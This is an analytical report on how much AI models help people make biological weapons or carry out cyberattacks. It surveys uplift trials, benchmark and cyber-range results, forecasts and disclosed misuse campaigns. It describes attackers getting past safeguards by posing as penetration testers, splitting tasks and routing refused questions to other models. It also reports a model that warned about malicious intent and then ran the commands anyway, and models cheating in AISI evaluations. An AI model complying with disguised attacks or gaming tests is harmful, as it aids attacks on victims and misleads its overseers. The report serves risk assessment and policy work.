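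Biology and cyber may be singled out partly because they are easier to test. A company can count the software flaws a model exploits more easily than the voters whose minds it changes. If only measurable dangers are tracked, a serious one can be left out because nobody has found a good test for it. Research can then reinforce the choice, as when Chin picked CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control for study because the leading companies already test for them.

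A fixed list can also miss weapons nobody has thought of. 80,000 Hours notes that physicists worked out the theory of nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima, and suggests that AI might speed up the development of atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. Developers can't write a classifier for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to monitor how people use models as well as test for known dangers.

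The best defense of the short lists is that they cover what a developer can block. A company can refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, but it can't learn from testing a model which general will command a drone army. Amodei worries more about seizures of power than about terrorists, but he handles the two separately. He suggests that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials.

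That division of labor makes sense if someone does the other half. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing models and planned to spend substantial money supporting it, while rules for autonomous weapons were one item in a list of ideas to consider.

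## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Biology's place at the top of those lists depends partly on how much models help attackers. To succeed, an attacker has to choose an agent, get the materials, make it in a laboratory and release it before anyone stops him.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, considers one person or a very small group trying to start an epidemic. The report identifies three technical barriers that future models might erode: finding a suitable virus, learning the laboratory work, and planning an attack that gets past existing defenses. Models can lower these barriers because overcoming them is largely a matter of knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. They help less with obtaining materials, manual skill, or the patience to repeat a failed experiment for weeks. Much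 of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over which of these barriers stop people.

### Exams for models

The weakest evidence comes from exams that a model takes by itself. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

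The test-taker must pick every true statement from a list, typically of four to ten. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right 1 time in 1,024. Human experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues, scored about 22%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

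The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same pattern with its own questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested could do so. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which is a little over 80%.

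These results show that the models have the knowledge, but not that a person could use it. Whoever wrote each question had already described the problem in a specialist's terms and selected the details that matter, whereas someone looking at a cloudy flask has to work out what to ask.

### Trials of planning

A better test compares people who have a model with people who don't. An early exercise, in 2023, had no comparison group. The researchers concluded that AI would give many people access to agents capable of causing a pandemic, but they hadn't checked what the same people could have found online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a skeptical review, describes a later study by the research organization RAND that included one. RAND asked 45 participants to plan a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The plans made with a model did not score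 significantly higher.

OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. By December 2024, no study comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet had found a statistically significant effect.

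Those null results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models several generations old. Later trials of planning found more uplift. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon as notable. It also criticizes earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists who had doctorates, those using the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best of their plans was not fully workable.

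The UK institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible ones compared with those using the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have. The institute gives no success rates, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

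All these trials end with a written plan that graders score, and a plan that scores well may still fail in practice. Companies also have mixed motives for testing their own products this way, since a high score suggests that a product is both dangerous and capable.

### A trial on computers

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, ran a broader trial of novices. They used eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT, and gave people up to 13 hours for the hardest. One group of 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one programming task each, with or without models.

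Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The exception was molecular biology, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models 25.3%.

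The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On that molecular biology test the models averaged 49.2% alone, so people were getting about half of what the models could offer. Models gave no gain on one long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

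The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the written results rest on those 10 people, some participants already had experience testing AI models, and a few found questions from two of the tests posted online. Although 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, this is limited evidence that the safeguards are weak. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so on many questions a model may have had no reason to refuse.

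### Trials in a laboratory

A few groups have watched novices do the physical work, mostly in small or short studies. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos, a US government laboratory. The employees, who had no laboratory experience, had to get common laboratory bacteria to make a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

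That gap could easily be luck. If ChatGPT had made no difference and the four successes had fallen at random among the ten people, three or more would have landed in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, and the paper's total for the internet group after a second attempt doesn't match its own account of who finished. The observers' accounts are more useful than the success counts. They saw an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and audio, repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

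The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day on tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Apart from safety training, they worked without guidance. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which group anyone was in.

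The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The group with access did slightly worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The detailed results are more favorable to the models. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a significant difference. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they added afterward, which combined all the tasks, they estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74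 to 2.62 that includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, such a trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the work harder in real life, and it split the work into separate pieces, some of them simplified.

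The UK institute has said, without giving numbers, that novices in its unpublished studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. In the Active Site trial, however, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Why high scores and a small effect can both be true

A model can beat virologists on an exam and still barely help undergraduates in a laboratory because the two results measure different things. The exam grades the model's answers to specialists' questions. In the laboratory, someone has to notice a problem, describe it, recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one, and weakness at any of these steps cancels the model's strength at the others.

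Hong and colleagues found that models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A trained biologist might have caught these errors. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but got the right materials at about the same rate. About 40% of the model users never uploaded a photograph, although a picture is often the quickest way to explain a failing experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to do the work by hand.

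Between the second week and the eighth, novices with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while novices without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

Another reason for the gap is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, mostly ones released before it began. Models have improved a great deal since then and people have had more practice with them, so a repeat today might find that they help more. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as an estimate of the worst case.

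### The skeptics' two claims

Skeptics are partly right when they say, as they often do, that the dangerous information is already public, which is why a good trial gives the comparison group the internet. Zhang and colleagues and the UK institute both found that AI still gave large gains over the internet on written tasks. A model can help without knowing any secrets because public knowledge is scattered through papers that specialists wrote for each other, and the model can find the part that answers one person's question and explain it at their level.

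The other claim is that the main obstacle is a lack of practical know-how, which scholars call tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. One example is the "hands-on feel" of growing bacteria, which Danzig mentioned in connection with Aum Shinrikyo. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* adds that knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to an attack.

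The Active Site result supports the skeptics less than it seems to. People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the task was supposed to be a good test of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Far fewer managed the DNA task, where the models' factual mistakes got in the way. Better models could fix such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention that newer models made for biology already make fewer of them.

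The need for patience, on the other hand, did look like a barrier. Of the 153 people, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, although the researchers paid them by the hour and offered a bonus for finishing. That fits Amodei's worry about his own argument, that many would-be attackers wouldn't persist, though a fanatic may be more persistent than a paid volunteer.

The skeptics' case is strongest for complete beginners. Neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the Active Site trial included trained biologists, who are far fewer than beginners but start much closer to being able to do harm. They need less help and would know how to use it. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the people with doctorates seemed to gain more than the students, and in the 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, the biologists gained a lot.

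### What led companies to add safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their protections in 2025, before anyone had laboratory results on this scale. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold, partly because of its novice trials. It has called tightening its protections "a precautionary decision", and the new protections narrowly targeted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI warned the same year that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted by Righetti). In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent with stronger biological safeguards, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its threshold but would treat it as though it had.

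Participants in the Active Site trial used Opus 4 itself, among other models, and it didn't help many of them finish. Anthropic was probably still right to be careful, because the trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect and the company had to decide in May, before the trial ended in August.

The safeguards also made a practical difference, though the UK institute has found a way around them in every system it has tested. On biological questions, its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

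By 2026 the claim had become much stronger than "we can't rule it out". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's assessments show that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It also says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The announcement gives no supporting numbers.

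Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions, even those about people's own blood tests, to a less capable model, Opus 5. On August 7, 2026, the company retrained the classifier, which then sent about 85% fewer of these questions to Opus 5 in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for most of their work.

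### The research requests that Anthropic disclosed

A month later, in its report for September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain. The worry has therefore widened from beginners copying known weapons to include skilled scientists developing something new.

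The report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support a weapons program. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. Outsiders can't check its account because it withholds the names of institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

The chikungunya grant application was the one request that Anthropic's classifier blocked. It came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the developer set the platform up to send another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

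In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks of planning bird flu experiments. The classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

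The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that can be used to develop either painkillers or poisons. The classifier hardly interfered, and Anthropic says this was intentional because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. One of these researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a cautious institute might also handle sensitive work this way.

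The New York Times article "Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons" reports that Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly. Anthropic's own claim is more limited. It says the cases are evidence that significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" is evading its controls, but not evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to such states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

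The cases also give little evidence about uplift. Saving an hour on a grant application is real help, but these were working scientists at institutes with laboratories, and nobody knows what they would have done without Claude. The cases do show how hard it is for a classifier to judge motive, and Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WHDH, that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

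### What forecasters expect

Several groups have tried to turn this evidence into a probability of an epidemic, which takes a lot of guesswork. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how various AI abilities and countermeasures would change that chance. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people before they learned the Active Site results and 65 of them again afterward. Their forecasts covered outbreaks, including those from laboratory accidents, that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Righetti's figures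 are one author's estimates and cover only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups.

| Source | Condition | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues (experts) | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| | AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with countermeasures | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before the Active Site results | 0.3% |
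| | After the results | 0.2% |
| | If a later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Lone attackers, without further help from AI | 0.15% |
| | Lone attackers, with AI coaching in the laboratory and in planning | 1.0% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year is a rise from about one such epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that the risk has been five times higher since then.

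That reading is hard to accept because the experts gave a higher risk if AI did well on an exam than if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, which ought to be far more dangerous. Perhaps they took a high exam score as a sign of fast general progress. The Active Site trial has since shown that good scores don't automatically mean an AI helps novices, and the median forecast fell slightly when forecasters learned of it.

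Forecasters underestimated how fast models would pass the exam and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Their median forecast for the Active Site trial was that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the group expected 7% of people with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

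Righetti's estimate assumes that models enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help them write satisfactory attack plans. Active Site found no such effect for mid-2025 models, though its margin of error just allows for a gain of about ten percentage points on its easier tasks. Under Righetti's assumptions, expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

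One of Righetti's assumptions conflicts with Amodei's view that people with the skill to make a weapon are unusually unlikely to want one. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to make a virus in a given year, presumably because it is the method they know. If so, amateurs who gain the ability add less danger per person than the experts who already had it. In the model, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold.

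The forecast with countermeasures is the most encouraging in the table, since the risk falls from 1.25% almost to its original level. It assumes that developers stop jailbreaks, that the law requires companies selling DNA to screen their orders, and that the weights of leading models stay private. The last assumption is already doubtful, since the UK institute estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best private ones.

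### Defenses outside AI

An attacker with help from an AI model may still need to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order for researchers can screen orders by checking whether they match a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want the DNA. Getting materials is the barrier AI lowers least, and screening strengthens that barrier no matter which model the customer has used.

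Screening of DNA orders is mostly optional in the United States. The Belfer Center at Harvard calls this a major gap, because the existing rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. An attacker needs only one careless company, and the MIT test, in which 36 of 38 providers filled a suspicious order, suggests that one would be easy to find. The center wants suppliers to verify customers, keep their lists of dangerous sequences up to date and report suspicious orders. Even if screening became compulsory, an attacker could still try suppliers in other countries, and Righetti lists help with evading screening among the things a future model might provide.

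RAND (2026) assumes that no single safeguard will be enough, and in August it proposed nine that would work together. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models, and one would expand the screening of materials and customers. Three would deter attackers by detecting outbreaks early, tracing who was responsible, and responding quickly. The last two aim to detect misuse by monitoring AI use in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

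The case for layering safeguards is partly arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of nine safeguards stops 30% of attempts. If they worked independently, only about 4% of attempts would get past all nine. But if the same people beat every safeguard, up to 70% might get through. RAND seems to allow for this by proposing safeguards aimed at different kinds of attacker. It expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a lone individual, while a state program can work around such barriers and is more likely to hold back if an attack becomes costlier or the risk of getting caught rises.

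RAND warns that some of these measures will take years to build and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. The chikungunya platform is a small example of how acting alone can fail. Anthropic blocked the request, banned the accounts and told other companies and governments what it had found, but within weeks the platform was sending the refused questions to another developer's model.

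## How much harm AI-enabled cyberattacks can do

There are documented cases of AI-aided cyberattacks, but not of AI-aided biological attacks. Hackers have used AI models in real break-ins since at least 2025 and have stolen a great deal of data with them, though this harm is far less severe than mass death.

### What an attack consists of

Most cyberattacks go through the same stages. Attackers look for targets and work out what software those targets run. Then they get in, perhaps with a stolen password, by tricking an employee, or through a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that gives people access they shouldn't have. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. The first computer the attackers reach is rarely the one they want, so they collect more passwords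 and move through the network. Then they do what they came to do, such as copying data, locking files for ransom or breaking equipment.

All of this used to require skilled people, who are scarce, and that limited how many victims a group could attack at once. AI models can now work at every stage. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 account of misuse that some hackers use a model only to write malicious software. Others let it run commands inside a victim's network while they choose each target themselves. In the most automated attacks, groups of AI agents break into several victims at once, for hours or days, with hardly any supervision. People still pick the targets, check the results and work out how to make money from them.

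Attacks in which AI does more of the work aren't necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic found, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly reduces the effort each attack takes, so one person can attack more victims, including some who weren't worth the trouble before.

### Three campaigns

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defenses, and they split the attack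 into tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People did the rest, including making the most important decisions, such as whether to start an attack and what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and testing it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

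The second campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and hit the Mexican government. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. According to TechRadar, Gambit found that a single unidentified attacker targeted nine government agencies and that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands on their systems. The attacker also fed stolen data to an OpenAI model, which turned it into 2,597 intelligence reports.

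Early coverage, such as Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, put the theft at 150 gigabytes and about 195 million identities. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of those records must be duplicates or out of date. The victims included the tax authority and the electoral institute. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands. Anthropic has since banned the accounts.

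Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the third campaign. A group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, targeted roughly 50 organizations in fields from energy to healthcare. Two members of the group were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group used "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divides the work among many others that run at the same time. The agents saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so the group could pick up where it had left off.

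Anthropic names three successful attacks, in which the group took students' personal data from an education-technology company, gained the ability to change a retailer's live systems, and collected names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group also had agents looking for new flaws around the clock, and one of these efforts found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic gives no percentage for the AI's share of the work in this case. It says the group concentrated its hands-on work on victims inside China, which makes it hard to judge how serious the attempts abroad were.

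The most worrying part of these cases is how modest the attackers' resources were. In another campaign Anthropic describes, one French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and similar organizations, and broke into at least 14. He paid nothing for the AI because he used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

On the other hand, Anthropic chooses its most notable cases to publish and can see only what people do with its own models. It says the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and none depended on an entirely new technique. It also found no hacking with its strongest models. These cases therefore show what older models can add, mostly speed and volume. The main loss in all of them was data.

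### How well models do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in two ways. In small exercises, a model has to find and exploit a single weakness, and in cyber ranges, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

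One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial controls. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, imitates a well-protected company doing sensitive research.

| Model | Results published | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
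| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | Full takeover in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | Success in every completed run; typically 42.6 hours and $429 |
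| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | Success in every completed run; typically 15.4 hours and $168 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest task each model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

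Mythos Preview then broke the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes about five doublings, or almost two years at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, which would exaggerate the jump. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes all the models look weaker than they are. A bigger problem is that AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill.

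The Last Ones was an easy target in one respect, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy partly addresses this limitation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with a security company and did not plant a route to the goal. The models were connected to the network but had no password for it. They were told to take over the research department's systems and worked out how by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

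AISI lists many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones, and a mistake in the router setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The computers ran automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. That last caveat matters most, because a security team could notice an attack at any point during the 15 hours it lasts.

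The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by asking organizations to reassess their risks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

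Tests on real software provide stronger evidence. OpenAI tested whether Astra could write exploits for 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. Because the weakness was in the browser itself, the number of potential victims would depend on how many people use that browser.

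### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided not to offer it to the public because attackers could use it to find zero-days. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead gave the model, through Project Glasswing, to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. SC Media puts the eventual number at about 200. The plan was for defenders to find and fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

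Three weeks later AISI reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public, had also completed The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, but it overestimated how close the two models' abilities were. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, and that the early tests had been too easy to show the difference.

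But GPT-5.5's safeguards were weak. The Decoder reports that, in six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Anthropic has since released its best model to the public, but with some of its abilities restricted. According to Anthropic, the publicly available Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. As with biology questions, Fable's classifiers block cybersecurity tasks or send them to a weaker model. OpenAI similarly released Astra in September 2026 but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

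This arrangement depends on how well the filters work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About 1 in 12 still got past the model's refusals, although classifiers provide another layer of protection. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so monitoring accounts matters as much as the refusal rate.

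### What the worst incidents have cost

The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, used no AI. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread between computers on its own and within hours had shut down companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

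In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. The outage grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft.

California's act sets its financial threshold at $1 billion. NotPetya cost about ten times that and the CrowdStrike outage more than five times, so a cyber incident can clearly be a catastrophe by that standard. Neither comes near the higher definitions. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts $100 billion as an example of a catastrophe, which is about ten times the cost of NotPetya, and OpenAI's 2023 figure was hundreds of billions.

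Both incidents were so expensive because many organizations relied on the same software. The campaigns Anthropic has disclosed mostly consisted of many separate break-ins that each harmed one victim. Cheaper hacking labor would lead to more of these break-ins, which, like everyday fraud, could cost billions in total without any single incident reaching the threshold.

AI could make another NotPetya more likely by finding flaws in widely used programs, as Astra has done, or by helping attackers break into a company that supplies software to many others. The second has already happened on a small scale, when criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The criminals might also have been able to destroy those customers' files, but extortionists have more to gain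 from stealing files.

Even a very costly attack of this kind might fall outside the act, which excludes cyberattacks carried out under meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person approved each major step, sometimes after reading for two minutes. A court would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight.

### From a cyberattack to mass death

Besides financial damage, California's definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A cyberattack could kill people by disrupting hospitals, electricity, or water, or through the theft of something that makes another weapon possible.

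The best evidence of harm comes from attacks on hospitals. In 2021 Russia-based criminals crippled the computers of Ireland's health service, an attack Irish defenders still remember grimly, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Such attacks usually kill indirectly, when an ambulance has to drive further or a test result arrives late, so the deaths are hard to count. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 American hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, between 2016 and 2021. Those deaths were spread over many attacks. An attacker who locked dozens of hospitals in one region at once might cause more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and AI agents that can handle many victims in parallel make that easier. Thousands of deaths would probably require an outage lasting weeks, with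 nowhere else to send patients.

Attacks on the power grid could do more harm, but there is less evidence for this. Hackers have caused blackouts, most clearly in Ukraine in December 2015, when about 225,000 customers lost power for a few hours before staff restored it by hand. A blackout has to last much longer to kill many people. After a winter storm cut power to millions of Texans for days in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. No known cyberattack has kept the power off for that long, and doing so would probably require damaging equipment that takes months to replace.

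In an exercise in the week before December 4, 2026, 29 NATO members and five partner countries defended virtual copies of their own systems. The Irish Times describes a map of Europe dotted with red where hackers had crippled the virtual power grids. One of Ireland's two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. Professional hackers played the enemy, so the exercise is better evidence about the grids than about AI. The nearest thing to a real AI case is a claim by ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Switching enough chargers at once could in principle unbalance a grid, but nobody has shown that the affiliates controlled enough of them.

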